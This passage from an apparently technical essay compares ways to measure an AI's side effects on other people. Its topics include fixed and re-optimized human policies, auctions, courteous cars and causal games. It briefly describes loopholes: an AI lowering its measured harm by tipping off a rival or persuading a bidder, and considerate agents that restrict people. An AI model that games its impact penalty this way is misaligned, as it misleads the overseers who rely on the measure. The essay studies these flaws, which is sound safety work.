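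where the $r^{(i)}_j$ are the reward functions that agent $i$ might have. The researchers do state their assumption about other people's policies: everyone except the AI follows a fixed policy. They give the reason too, which is that the problem then stays Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the AI's action.

They tested this in a grid world based on Minecraft, where two agents each need the only key to a factory in order to make a box and leave. The other agent follows a script. It collects the key if it can, then the hammer and the wood, and if the key is missing it waits by one of the key's storage places until the caring agent brings it back. With the caring agent's weight on its own reward set to 1, the results depended on the weight $\alpha_2$ that it gave to the other agent:

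| Weight on the other agent | What the caring agent does | Caring agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so a very small weight on the other agent's reward is enough to make the caring agent return it. But the −123 depends on the other agent's script. If that agent had learned that the key never comes back, it might race for the key at the start, since both agents begin in the same corner. The caring agent's choice would then have a different effect.

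In another version, the agents act in turn, and the caring agent finishes before the other one enters. The other agent learns its own policy by trial and error. If it has learned the best thing to do in every situation the caring agent might leave behind, its fixed policy is also its re-optimized policy. For example, a resident who already shovels whenever he finds snow doesn't need a new policy when snow is left for him. Acting in turn removes most of the difficulty, but the researchers acknowledge that the real world doesn't usually work this way. They suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out is close to this case.

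A fixed policy can also give the AI a reason to restrict people. In one illustration, agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the AI gives agent 2 a weight of 1, it takes the long way around. If the weight is 10, the AI also expects agent 3 to walk through the garden, so it loses 50 to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way too. An AI designed to be considerate can therefore still show the clinginess that worried Turner.

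*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* describes a different way to value other people's situations. The AI learns $Q$-values for random rewards from its own experience, then uses them to value the other person's position as if it were its own. The test is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. In the grid world, an AI that enters a vat is stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from its own experience that being trapped is bad. In the four layouts with a trapped person, the AI rescued them in at least 99.5% of episodes with the full method, and in at most 0.3% with only the task reward and the side-effect penalty. In the simplest layout with an empty vat, the AI with the full method left the vat intact 99.2% of the time.

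The trapped person never moves, so the experiment needs no assumption about how people respond. In other settings, the method would make the AI predict that a person copes as well as the AI would in the same place. A snow-clearing robot that valued the resident's position this way might calculate that snow leaves him no worse off, because the robot could clear the path itself.

The assumption is clearest in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), which studies AI assistants that help one user and get in the way of a bystander. The paper measures empowerment, the degree to which an agent's actions influence which states come next. It counts a bystander as disempowered if his empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant that acts at random. The user and the bystander keep the same policies in both cases. The paper does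 not model the bystander as learning a best response, and it leaves adaptive bystanders to future work.

Across 400 random layouts, assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on their abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Those trained to infer the user's goal disempowered him in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for those trained to increase the user's empowerment. The researchers suspect the second figure is lower because that objective already accounted for a bystander who moves at random. So even a crude model of other people's behavior may affect whether an AI restrains them.

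### Models in which people adapt

Work that goes further has so far dropped the assumption only in part. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase the number of goals people are able to attain. The robot works out a policy for each person $h$ with goal $g_h$:

$$\pi_h=\nu_h\,\pi^0_h+(1-\nu_h)\cdot\text{softmax}_{\beta_h}\,Q^m_h.$$

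With probability $\nu_h$, the person follows a habit $\pi^0_h$. Otherwise, they choose according to the values $Q^m_h$ of their options, and pick better ones more reliably when $\beta_h$ is high. These values are calculated on the assumption that the robot will take the worst action its commitments still allow, so people's policies change when the robot makes a promise.

In the snow game's idle world, a resident who follows his habit half the time and otherwise chooses perfectly would stay home half the time and shovel the other half. His expected loss would be $0.5\times6+0.5\times3=4.5$, between the losses under fixed and re-optimized policies.

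The worst-case assumption fits the resident better than the burglar. Unless the robot has committed not to patrol, a burglar who expects the worst stays away, so the robot would underestimate the danger of idling. Heitzig and Potham chose the assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

Heitzig and Potham's later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), instead takes the human policy as given. That policy can include people's adaptation to the robot's past actions, but it doesn't depend on the robot's policy, which people can't observe. Under this assumption, the resident may start to shovel after finding snow for several mornings, but not on the first morning just because the robot has a new policy.

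### Learned policies as data

The best argument for fixed policies is that designers can learn them by watching people. To predict a re-optimized policy, designers need a theory of what people want, what options they have, what they believe about the AI and how well they choose. That theory may also predict more than one policy. Heitzig and Potham avoid assuming an equilibrium partly because a game can have several, and partly because learning becomes unstable when everyone's policy depends on everyone else's. A fixed-policy penalty requires much less modeling. Krakovna notes that predicting what happens when the AI idles requires only a partial model of the environment that gives the result of idling in each state.

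People also act out of habit, especially over short periods. A resident who wakes to find snow on the path has a few minutes to decide what to do and probably won't rethink his whole routine.

However, as long as the robot clears the path every time, designers have no data on how the resident responds to snow, so his "learned" response is a guess. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the AI could learn what happens when it does nothing because it acted at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, and the simulated people didn't change in the meantime. A real robot that skipped enough mornings to learn the resident's response could change that response, because he would have a reason to buy a shovel.

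Reliance on an AI can change people's abilities as well as their habits. In the model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), a person's skill $\theta$, between 0 and 1, changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta=\theta(1-\theta)\big((1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\,\theta\big),$$

where $p$ is how much the person delegates to the AI and $\Delta$ sets how quickly delegation erodes skill. Delegation grows whenever the AI makes smaller errors than the person. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI can therefore delegate more, lose skill and have even more reason to delegate.

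If the AI then idles for good, $p$ drops to 0 and skill recovers at the rate $\theta(1-\theta)^2$. For someone whose skill has fallen to 0.1, that rate is 0.081, compared with 0.148 for someone at one third. A designer can use what they learned about this person while the AI was active to describe the first days of its absence fairly well, but the description becomes less accurate as the person's skill returns. Similarly, a resident who has relied on the robot for years may stay home after the first snowfall because he no longer owns a shovel, and the designer can't tell from a record of his clear mornings how long he will take to buy one.

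## The case for letting other people re-optimize

A resident who no longer owns a shovel will eventually buy one. Suppose the robot idles for a winter with twenty snowy mornings. The resident loses 20 × 6 = 120 if he keeps his rule of staying home, and 20 × 3 = 60 if he shovels every time. If he stays home on the first morning, buys a shovel that afternoon and uses it from then on, he loses 6 + 19 × 3 = 63 (ignoring the price of the shovel), which is much closer to the re-optimized figure of 60.

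The argument for re-optimized policies is that people make other arrangements when they have to do without something. An AI's effect is then the difference between the real world and one in which people have made those arrangements. The resident's past behavior is consistent with him sitting at home all winter, but he would soon make other arrangements.

The same reasoning applies to technology in general. Suppose a ferry has served an island for thirty years, so nobody built a bridge. If the ferry stopped tomorrow, the islanders would be stranded for a while. But if it had never run, they would have built the bridge or moved to the mainland. An estimate of what the ferry has done for the island over those thirty years should compare it with that outcome, not with thirty years of stranded islanders.

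Holding people's choices fixed can also make an AI look less important than it is. A town council that used replayed actions or fixed policies would value the robot's patrol at 0 and cancel it, and the residents would lose 10 once the burglar found out. To predict what will happen without the robot, the council has to consider how the burglar will respond.

### What an auction charges for

Economists have long measured effects on others this way. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after three economists, people report how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value. Under the usual payment rule, the Clarke rule, each participant $i$ then pays

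$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*),$$

where $v_j(x)$ is the value of outcome $x$ to participant $j$, and $x^*$ is the outcome the mechanism picked. The first term is the most that everyone else could have had if $i$ had been absent. The second is what they actually have. The payment is therefore the loss that $i$'s presence causes the others, which economists call an externality.

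Suppose Ana, Ben and an AI bid for the only parking bay on a street. The bay is worth 10 to the AI, 7 to Ana and 4 to Ben. The AI gets it, so Ana and Ben have 0. If the AI were absent, Ana would get the bay, and she and Ben would have 7 between them. The AI therefore pays 7. Ana and Ben pay nothing, because the AI would still have won if either of them had been absent.

To freeze the others' allocation instead, we remove the AI and leave Ana and Ben as they are, with no bay. The two methods give very different results:

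| | Others' allocation frozen | Others re-optimized |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the bay without the AI | Nobody | Ana |
| Total value without the AI | 0 | 7 |
| AI's contribution to total value | 10 | 3 |
| Cost of the AI to the others | 0 | 7 |

In the frozen world, the bay stands empty while two people want it.

The payment has to use the re-optimized figure, or people would have a reason to lie. With frozen allocations, nobody would pay anything. Ben could claim the bay was worth 100 to him and get it for free, which would reduce the total value from 10 to 4. Under the Clarke rule, he would owe 10 for a bay worth 4 to him, so he does better to report his real value and not get the bay.

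The frozen rule fails because Ben's bid changes his own baseline. If he wins, nobody has the bay in the frozen world, and if he loses, the AI has it. The re-optimized baseline is 10 whatever he bids. An impact penalty can have the same problem. The resident keeps staying home only because the robot always clears the path, so a baseline that holds this habit fixed is partly the robot's own doing and a poor standard for judging it.

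However, the auction has two advantages that an impact penalty lacks. Bidders report what they want, so the mechanism can calculate what they would have had without the AI. It also reallocates the bay for the good of the whole group, whereas people who re-optimize on their own choose what is best for themselves, as the burglar does.

### Difference rewards

Engineers who train many programs to work together also need to measure what each one contributes, and they usually hold the others fixed. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave each agent a reward of the form

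$$G(\zeta)-G(\mathrm{CL}(\zeta)),$$

where $\zeta$ is the complete history of the system, $G$ is how well the system as a whole does, and $\mathrm{CL}$ "clamps" part of the history by setting it to zero. In the simplest version, the clamped part is the agent's own action, and everyone else does what they really did. This is replayed actions. Researchers now call such rewards difference rewards.

Wolpert and colleagues named theirs the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which an angel shows a man how his town would have turned out if he had never been born. In the film, his neighbors live quite different lives without him. The clamped world is more artificial, and Wolpert and colleagues call it "fictional" because it doesn't have to obey the rules by which the system evolves. They consider this a crucial strength because a designer can calculate the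 reward without predicting what would have happened if the agent had been absent.

They tested the difference reward on a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go out. A night's total enjoyment is highest when six agents attend and falls as the crowd grows beyond that. There are too many agents for every night to have six, so the best arrangement is to have six on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. In a typical run, agents with the difference reward had found this arrangement by week 2,000, with an average group score of 13.05. Agents that all received the group's total score as their reward reached 6.01, because each one had trouble telling how its own choice affected the total. Agents that split each night's score among those who attended reached 3.25.

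An agent's choice of night has almost no effect on what the others choose, so holding them fixed does no harm here. The subtracted term then stays the same whatever the agent does, and the agent can't raise its reward by making the group worse off. If the others react, the theorem behind the method requires the designer to clamp everything the agent affects, including the affected parts of other agents' behavior. In the auction, Ben's bid determines who gets the bay. Clamping Ben alone would give him 4 for winning and 0 for losing, so he would still want to exaggerate.

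*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that the method works whichever fixed action the designer substitutes for the agent's own. Subtracting a constant from a reward doesn't change the agent's incentives, whatever the constant is. But impact penalties take an absolute value or count only losses, so the position of the baseline determines which behavior the AI is penalized for.

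### Removing a car from traffic

A study of self-driving cars shows why researchers still hold other people's behavior fixed. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated the road networks of Ingolstadt in Germany and Provins in France. Human drivers spent 300 days learning which routes suited them. The researchers then replaced some of the drivers with self-driving cars, which learned their routes over 10,000 more days. From day 301, the remaining humans stopped learning and chose routes at random according to the habits they had formed.

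Some of the self-driving cars counted the delay they caused others as well as their own travel time. To calculate that delay, the researchers removed one car, kept everyone else's route and departure time, and ran the day again. In Ingolstadt, with 40% of cars self-driving, human drivers' travel times rose by 1.66% when the self-driving cars counted only their own travel time, and by 1.06% when they also counted the delay to others with a weight of 0.1. The self-driving cars also did very slightly better with that weight, and travel times across the whole system improved by 0.88% instead of 0.50%. Larger weights helped human drivers more but slowed the self-driving cars and eventually the system as a whole.

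Real drivers would change routes if a road became less crowded. Suppose nine people and one robot car cross a town every morning. The main road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, and the ring road always takes 8.5 minutes. In equilibrium, eight cars, including the robot, use the main road and two use the ring road. If we remove the robot and keep everyone else's route fixed, the seven remaining drivers on the main road take 7 minutes instead of 8, so by this measure the robot delays other people by 7 minutes in total.

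But one of the drivers on the ring road can now save half a minute by switching to the main road. Once she does, the main road takes 8 minutes again, and nobody else gains by switching. She is then the only driver who saves any time because of the robot's absence. Re-optimization raised the AI's harm to others from 0 to 7 in the auction, but here it reduces the harm from 7 minutes to half a minute. The drivers would be better off as a group if they all kept their old routes.

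Re-optimization also takes much more computation. With about 414 self-driving cars and 10,000 days of training, Psarou and colleagues needed about 4.1 million extra simulations even with human drivers' routes frozen. If the drivers had to relearn their routes for 300 days in each simulation, the total would exceed a billion simulated days. Even with frozen routes, the researchers tried to reduce the computation. Charging only the 40% of self-driving cars whose choices mattered most cut the extra simulations to about 2.5 million, but human travel times rose by 1.25% instead of 1.06%.

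### Courteous cars

Re-optimization is easier when the AI only has to predict one person for a short time. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, started from the observation that self-driving cars had become more aggressive as they got better at predicting people. A car that knows a driver will brake to avoid a collision can cut in front of him. The researchers therefore added a courtesy term to the robot car's cost:

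$$C_R=C_R^{\text{self}}+\lambda_c\max\{0,\;C_H-C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ covers the robot's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. $C_H$ is the same sort of cost for the human driver, given what the robot plans to do. $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have achieved if the robot had behaved differently, and $\lambda_c$ is the weight on courtesy.

Adding the driver's whole cost would penalize the robot for inconvenience it didn't cause. The term also doesn't count improvements. The justification for this is prospect theory, a psychological theory that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

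They considered three alternatives for the robot: it isn't on the road at all, it does whatever is best for the driver, or it keeps doing what it was doing a moment ago. The driver chooses his best action in each one. In many situations the choice makes no difference, because the driver would simply carry on at the same speed. But when a driver wants to turn right and a robot car is approaching from his left, the choice determines who goes first:

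| What the robot does in the alternative | What the driver does in the alternative | What the courteous robot really does |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't there | Turns at once | Slows down and lets him go |
| It helps the driver | Turns at once | Slows down and lets him go |
| It keeps its speed | Slows down | Goes first |

Suppose the driver's cost of waiting is 4, the robot's cost of slowing down is 2, and $\lambda_c$ is 1. If the robot isn't there in the alternative, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is 0, so the robot's penalty for going first is 4 and it prefers to slow down. If the robot keeps its speed in the alternative, the driver would have waited anyway, so $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is 4 and the robot can go first without any penalty. Both alternatives are reasonable descriptions of a robot that does nothing, but the second is more lenient and lets a robot that is already driving aggressively use its own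 aggression as the baseline.

In the other simulations, courtesy had the intended effect. A selfish robot changed lanes just in front of the driver and made him brake. As $\lambda_c$ rose, the robot left a larger gap, and when the driver was going faster, the courteous robot merged behind him. When turning left, a courteous robot also waited in the middle of the junction until an oncoming driver had passed.

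One result resembles Turner's clingy agents. The robot had to pull into the driver's lane to get around an obstacle, and a third car was behind it. The baseline was a robot that did whatever was best for the driver. With a high enough courtesy weight $\lambda_c$, the robot reversed to block the third car until the driver had passed, because it was courteous only to the driver.

The researchers also tested whether people drive this way. They took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian highway, inferred the drivers' cost functions from 100 of them, and used these to predict the other 53. The predicted paths were closer to the real ones when the model included the courtesy term. Testing on the other 53 matters because an extra term would improve the fit to the first 100 anyway. The result supports courtesy in general, but it probably can't show which alternative drivers have in mind, because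 all three give the same baseline in a simple lane change.

Courteous cars provide an argument against replaying actions. If a robot cuts in and the driver brakes, replaying his actions on an empty road would make him brake there too. The braking would then cancel out of the comparison, and the robot wouldn't be penalized for it. But the experiments with these cars don't help us choose between fixed and re-optimized policies. The driver in the model already has a best response to everything the robot might do, so he doesn't need a new policy when the robot is gone.

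Later work on courtesy compared the driver's behavior, instead of his costs, with and without the robot. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) modeled a driver who usually picks his better options. The robot loses reward as the probabilities of his actions move away from what they would be without the robot. In simulated roundabouts, a purely courteous car kept an average distance of 10.26 meters from the other car, compared with 8.74 for a selfish one, and the two cars got past each other in 4.38 seconds instead of 4.63.

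Like any penalty on absolute change, this one also counts changes the driver welcomes, such as going earlier because the robot has held back other traffic.

Wang and colleagues then looked for courtesy in 219 recorded encounters at roundabouts. Among drivers joining the roundabout, courtesy accounted for 49% of driving style at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs, and 14% at a German one with yield signs. The researchers attribute the difference between the two yield-sign roundabouts to culture, but they had only 25 encounters from one and 26 from the other, which is weak evidence about two countries.

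*Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) assumes that the human driver originally planned to drive at the speed limit, instead of predicting what he would do without the robot. It penalizes the robot by the square of the difference between the speed limit and his actual speed. The robot is therefore penalized for slowing him down even if he would have been stuck behind a truck anyway.

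### Doses that someone else would have bought

Re-optimization can also excuse an AI for harm that someone else would have done. Suppose an AI buys a pharmacy's last 100 doses of a medicine, leaving none for patients. If the AI had done nothing, a rival would have bought 90 doses and left 10. The AI deprived the patients of 100 doses if we hold the rival's actions fixed, but only 10 if we let the rival re-optimize. Holding the rival's policy fixed could give either answer, depending on whether that policy was already to buy 90 doses if they were available.

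This discount is called replaceability, and there are good arguments for it. If the AI had done nothing, the patients would have had only 10 more doses. A measure that ignores this can lead to worse choices. Suppose the AI could instead buy 50 doses in another town, where nobody else wants to buy up the stock. If the rival's behavior is frozen, the first purchase counts as 100 lost doses and the second as 50, so a low-impact AI picks the second. Patients then lose 50 doses instead of 10 because of the AI.

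We also discount credit for good deeds by what others would have done. If a charity delivers 100 doses and another charity would otherwise have delivered 90 of them, the first charity has added 10 doses. It seems inconsistent to discount the credit but not the blame.

The main argument against the discount is that the AI took the 100 doses and the rival took none. A thief who steals a bicycle is responsible for the theft even if another thief was about to steal it. Turner's responsibility argument supports the same view, since replaying the rival's actions neither penalizes the AI for what others do in response to it nor gives it a discount for what they would have done.

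The discounted figures also don't add up to the total harm. The patients have lost 100 doses, but the AI is held responsible for only 10 of them, and the rival, who bought nothing, for none. The gap is larger with two copies of the same AI, each of which would buy all 100 doses if the other didn't. Whichever one buys them has a measured harm of 0, because the other would have bought them instead. Neither copy has any measured impact, even though every patient goes without.

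One solution is to imagine all the systems idling together. Sun and colleagues do this by treating all the robot cars under their control as a single car. With both copies idle, 100 doses remain, so together they are responsible for 100. But this requires someone to decide which systems belong to the group, and it doesn't help if the rival is a person or another company's AI.

The Shapley value divides the loss differently. The AI adds a loss of 100 if it is considered first and 10 if it is considered after the rival, so its share is the average, 55. The rival's share is 45, so the shares add up to 100, but the rival gets almost half the blame for a purchase he didn't make.

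The discount also depends on a prediction that nobody can check. If the rival would have bought the doses with probability $q$, the AI's expected harm is $100-90q$, which is 10 when he is certain to buy and 28 when the probability is 0.8. An AI that wants a low penalty therefore has an incentive to predict many ruthless rivals. It might even create one by telling him about the doses before buying them, which could reduce the measured harm of its purchase from 100 to 10. A baseline in which the AI does nothing from the start closes this loophole, because in that baseline the AI never tells the rival. The auction has a similar weakness, since the AI's payment would fall from 7 to 4 if it could persuade Ana to bid 0.

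The discount seems right for measuring what patients lost because the AI acted, but it's much less convincing as a rule for penalizing an AI, since the penalty would be lowest where many others are ready to do the same harm.

### More than one way to re-optimize

Re-optimization also assumes there is one best set of policies for people to move to. Suppose two neighbors share a path, which the robot clears every morning. If the robot idles, either neighbor can clear the path alone, but whoever does so loses 3. If neither does, each loses 10. Each would like the other to do the work, a situation game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma.

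If one neighbor is sure to shovel, the other's best response is to stay inside. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for either one to shovel while the other doesn't. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both leave it to chance. A neighbor is willing to do this only if shoveling and waiting cost him the same on average. Shoveling costs 3. If the other neighbor shovels with probability $p$, waiting costs $10(1-p)$ on average. So

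$$3=10(1-p),\qquad p=0.7.$$

Each neighbor then expects to lose 3, whatever he does. Since nobody loses anything when the robot clears the path, its impact is the neighbors' total loss in the idle world. The last column of the table gives the robot's net reward if it earns 5 for clearing the path and the penalty has a scale of 1:

| Equilibrium without the robot | First neighbor's loss | Second neighbor's loss | Measured impact | Robot's net reward for clearing |
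|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbor shovels | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Second neighbor shovels | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Each shovels with probability 0.7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | −1 |

The robot clears the path if the designer assumes one of the first two equilibria, and leaves it if the designer assumes the third. The definition of re-optimized policies doesn't specify which equilibrium to use. The auction avoids this problem because the mechanism picks an outcome with the highest total value, and tied outcomes all have the same total.

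One option is to report the robot's impact as a range, from 3 to 6. Some conclusions still hold in every equilibrium, such as that the neighbors are better off with the robot than without it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* defines causal questions this way, in terms of whether a change would have some effect in every Nash equilibrium.

To calculate a penalty, the designer still has to pick a number from the range. The cautious choice is 6 if all change counts as impact, because it gives the largest penalty. If only losses count, the cautious choice is 3, from the idle world in which the neighbors cope best. As with the broken gate, damage worth 5 then gets a penalty of 2, whereas using 6 would give no penalty.

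The range can also be too wide to be useful. With ten neighbors instead of two, the total expected loss is 3 if one of them always clears the path, and 30 if all ten leave it to chance in the same way, because each still expects to lose 3. In the second case, each shovels with a probability of only about 0.13, so the path stays blocked on about 26% of mornings, compared with 9% with two neighbors.

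The average loss also doesn't show how much the loss varies from morning to morning. With two neighbors in the mixed equilibrium, exactly one shovels 42% of the time, for a total loss of 3. Both shovel 49% of the time, for a total loss of 6, and neither shovels 9% of the time, for a total loss of 20. The average loss is 6. On the first morning without the robot, the neighbors may not be in any equilibrium, since neither knows what the other will do.

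Knowing more about the neighbors can narrow the range. If one of them always shoveled before the robot came, he will probably do so again. The order in which they act also matters. If one neighbor gets up an hour before the other and leaves the snow, the later riser finds the path blocked and clears it, because he would rather lose 3 than 10. The early riser can predict this, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, he leaves the snow to the later riser and the total loss is 3. This holds only if the later riser can see that nobody has cleared the path and still has time to do it himself.

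## What others can see when the AI stops, and how long they have to respond

The later riser clears the path because he can see the snow and still has time to shovel. The burglar in the patrol game can't see that the robot is idle tonight, so he stays away. The two men may be equally sensible but know different things, so neither fixed nor re-optimized policies can be the right assumption in general. People keep their policies if they don't find out that the AI has stopped, and change them if they find out in time and expect it to stay stopped.

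### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* provides a notation for this called a causal game, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Decision nodes stand for the players' choices, utility nodes for what each player gains or loses, and chance nodes for anything else that matters, such as the weather. An arrow into a decision node means that the player sees whatever is at the other end before choosing.

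The snow game has an arrow from the robot's decision to the resident's, because the resident sees the path before he decides, but the patrol game has no arrow from tonight's patrol to the burglar's decision.

Once every player has a policy, the diagram gives a probability for each outcome:

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(x,d,u)=\prod_{V}\Pr(v\mid \mathrm{pa}_V)\cdot\prod_{D}\pi_D(d\mid \mathrm{pa}_D).$$

The first product covers the chance and utility nodes, and the second covers the decisions. $\pi_D$ is the policy for decision $D$, and $\mathrm{pa}$ stands for the values of the nodes with arrows into a given node.

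This formula takes the policies as given. To show where they come from, the researchers add a *mechanism node* for each policy, with an arrow to the decision the policy governs. The chance and utility nodes also get mechanism nodes, which hold their probabilities and payoffs. An arrow from one mechanism node to a policy's mechanism node means that the player choosing that policy takes the first node into account. The resident's best policy depends on the robot's policy, so an arrow runs from the robot's mechanism node to the resident's.

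A *post-policy intervention* changes something after the players have chosen their policies, when they can no longer adapt. Suppose someone switches off the snow robot for one morning without warning. To calculate the result, we find the equilibrium of the original game and then set the robot's decision to "idle". We leave the resident's policy unchanged, so he still stays home when he sees snow and loses 6, as he does under fixed policies.

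A *pre-policy intervention* is a change that the players know about before they choose, so we change the game first and then find the equilibrium. If the resident knows that the robot's policy is now to idle, the change affects his policy through the arrow between the two mechanism nodes. He decides to shovel and loses 3, as under re-optimized policies.

The diagram can also represent replayed actions. We set the robot's decision to "idle" and the resident's to "walk". Fixing the resident's decision removes the arrow that lets him respond to the snow, so he loses 10.

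The two interventions differ in what other people know, not in who acts first. If a robot stops patrolling weeks before a burglar chooses his target but the burglar hasn't heard about it, the change is still post-policy.

### A firm that doesn't know

The researchers' main example is a hiring game from the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system can see whether she went but not her temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to her payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

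This game has several equilibria. In one, no worker goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree but would reject anyone who had one. Since no graduates apply, the firm loses nothing by planning to reject them, just as the resident loses nothing by staying home while the robot clears the path. In another, every worker goes to university and the firm hires them all.

Now suppose someone forces the worker to go to university, whatever her temperament. Her average cost is 1.5. If the firm doesn't know she was forced, it keeps its policy. In the equilibrium where it rejects graduates, she gets no job, so her expected payoff is −1.5. In the equilibrium where it hires them, her expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

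If the firm knows beforehand that every worker has to go to college, it can't infer a worker's temperament from her degree. It gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average by hiring her and loses 0.5 by rejecting her, so it hires her. Her expected payoff is then 3.5, and she can no longer end up with −1.5.

The paper also considers a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it hires everyone, and a worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know and still rejects graduates, the half who go to university get −1.5 and the other half get 5, for an average of 1.75.

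### When only some people find out

These calculations assume that a change is visible to every player or to none. In practice, some people may notice that an AI is idle while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* covers these cases by letting each player adapt only to changes they can see. For example, the worker might have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that she doesn't know about.

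We can add this to the patrol game. Suppose the residents can bolt their windows at a cost of 2 a night, which keeps the burglar out, and that he can see from the street whether they have done so. While the robot patrols, they don't bother. If the robot idles tonight, the result depends on who has heard:

| Who knows that the robot is idle | What the residents do | What the burglar does | Residents' loss |
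|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leave the windows unbolted | Stays away | 0 |
| Only the burglar | Leave the windows unbolted | Breaks in | 10 |
| Only the residents | Bolt the windows | Stays away | 2 |
| Everyone | Bolt the windows | Stays away | 2 |

The loss is 0 if the intervention is fully post-policy and 2 if it is fully pre-policy. If only the burglar knows about the intervention, the loss is 10, so partial knowledge can give a larger loss than either extreme.

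The researchers have an algorithm for such cases. It first groups the changes into batches, so that each player has seen the game exactly as it stands after one of the batches. It makes the first batch of changes, finds an equilibrium of the resulting game, and fixes the policies of the players who won't see any further changes. It repeats these steps for each later batch, keeping the policies it has already fixed. Once every policy is fixed, it calculates the outcome.

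If only the burglar knows, the first batch is empty. The algorithm finds the equilibrium with the robot on patrol, in which the residents leave their windows unbolted, and fixes the residents' policy. The second batch makes the robot idle, and the burglar responds to the idle robot and the unbolted windows by breaking in.

Sometimes two players have each seen something the other hasn't, so the algorithm has to undo the changes one player saw before it makes the ones the other saw. If only the residents know that the robot is idle, the algorithm makes the robot idle while the residents choose, puts it back on patrol while the burglar chooses, and then makes it idle again to calculate the outcome. The researchers prove that they can arrange any combination of visible changes this way.

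However, the calculation is intractable in general, meaning its running time can grow too quickly with the size of the game. The researchers expect algorithms like this to be practical only when there are few players, few actions and not too many connections in the diagram. They use only small examples and leave larger tests to future work.

The algorithm also needs a single equilibrium at each step. When there are several, it picks one at random, with equal probability. An impact penalty calculated this way could change between runs, as with the two neighbors who share a path. Averaging over many runs would remove the variation, but it would assume, for no particular reason, that people are equally likely to settle on any of the equilibria.

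### What people believe about what others know

In the third row of the table, the residents bolt their windows because they assume the burglar also knows. If they knew he hadn't heard, they would leave the windows unbolted and lose nothing. So we need to know both what people have seen and what they believe others know.

The same difficulty arises in one of the researchers' own examples, based on the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect. They get one year in prison each if both cooperate and two years each if both defect. If only one defects, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and serve four years in total.

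Suppose someone tells Alice, falsely, that both will go free if both cooperate. She now sees two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect, and the researchers assume she is equally likely to play either. Bob has heard nothing and defects. Half the time Alice cooperates and they serve five years in total, and half the time she defects and they serve four. The false promise of a lighter sentence therefore raises the expected total from four years to 4.5.

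The result is the same when the offer is real and only Bob hasn't heard about it, as long as Alice believes he has. If she knows he hasn't, she expects him to defect, so she defects too and the total stays at four years.

To represent such cases, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, 2025) extend multi-agent influence diagrams, on which causal games are based, so that players can have different beliefs about which game they are playing and about each other's beliefs. Their example is an AI agent undergoing an evaluation. They show that the usual equilibrium concepts carry over, but argue that these are often unrealistic when players start from different beliefs. They propose a solution in which players work out best responses recursively.

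Designers therefore have to specify whether anyone would notice that the AI is idle, since the published definitions of idling mostly don't specify this. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the AI never turns on, so its designers would soon find out. An AI that takes a "noop" doesn't announce it, so only people who see its work would know.

### The leader and the follower

Whether people know can also reverse the direction of an AI's measured effect. The researchers who studied partly visible changes show how in a game from the computer scientists Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer. A leader chooses T or B, and a follower chooses L or R without seeing the leader's choice. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first:

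| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader does better with T whatever the follower does, since 2 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 3. The follower's best response to T is L, so the only equilibrium is T and L, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 1.

Now suppose the leader switches from T to B:

| | Payoffs after the switch | Change for the leader | Change for the follower |
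|---|---|---|---|
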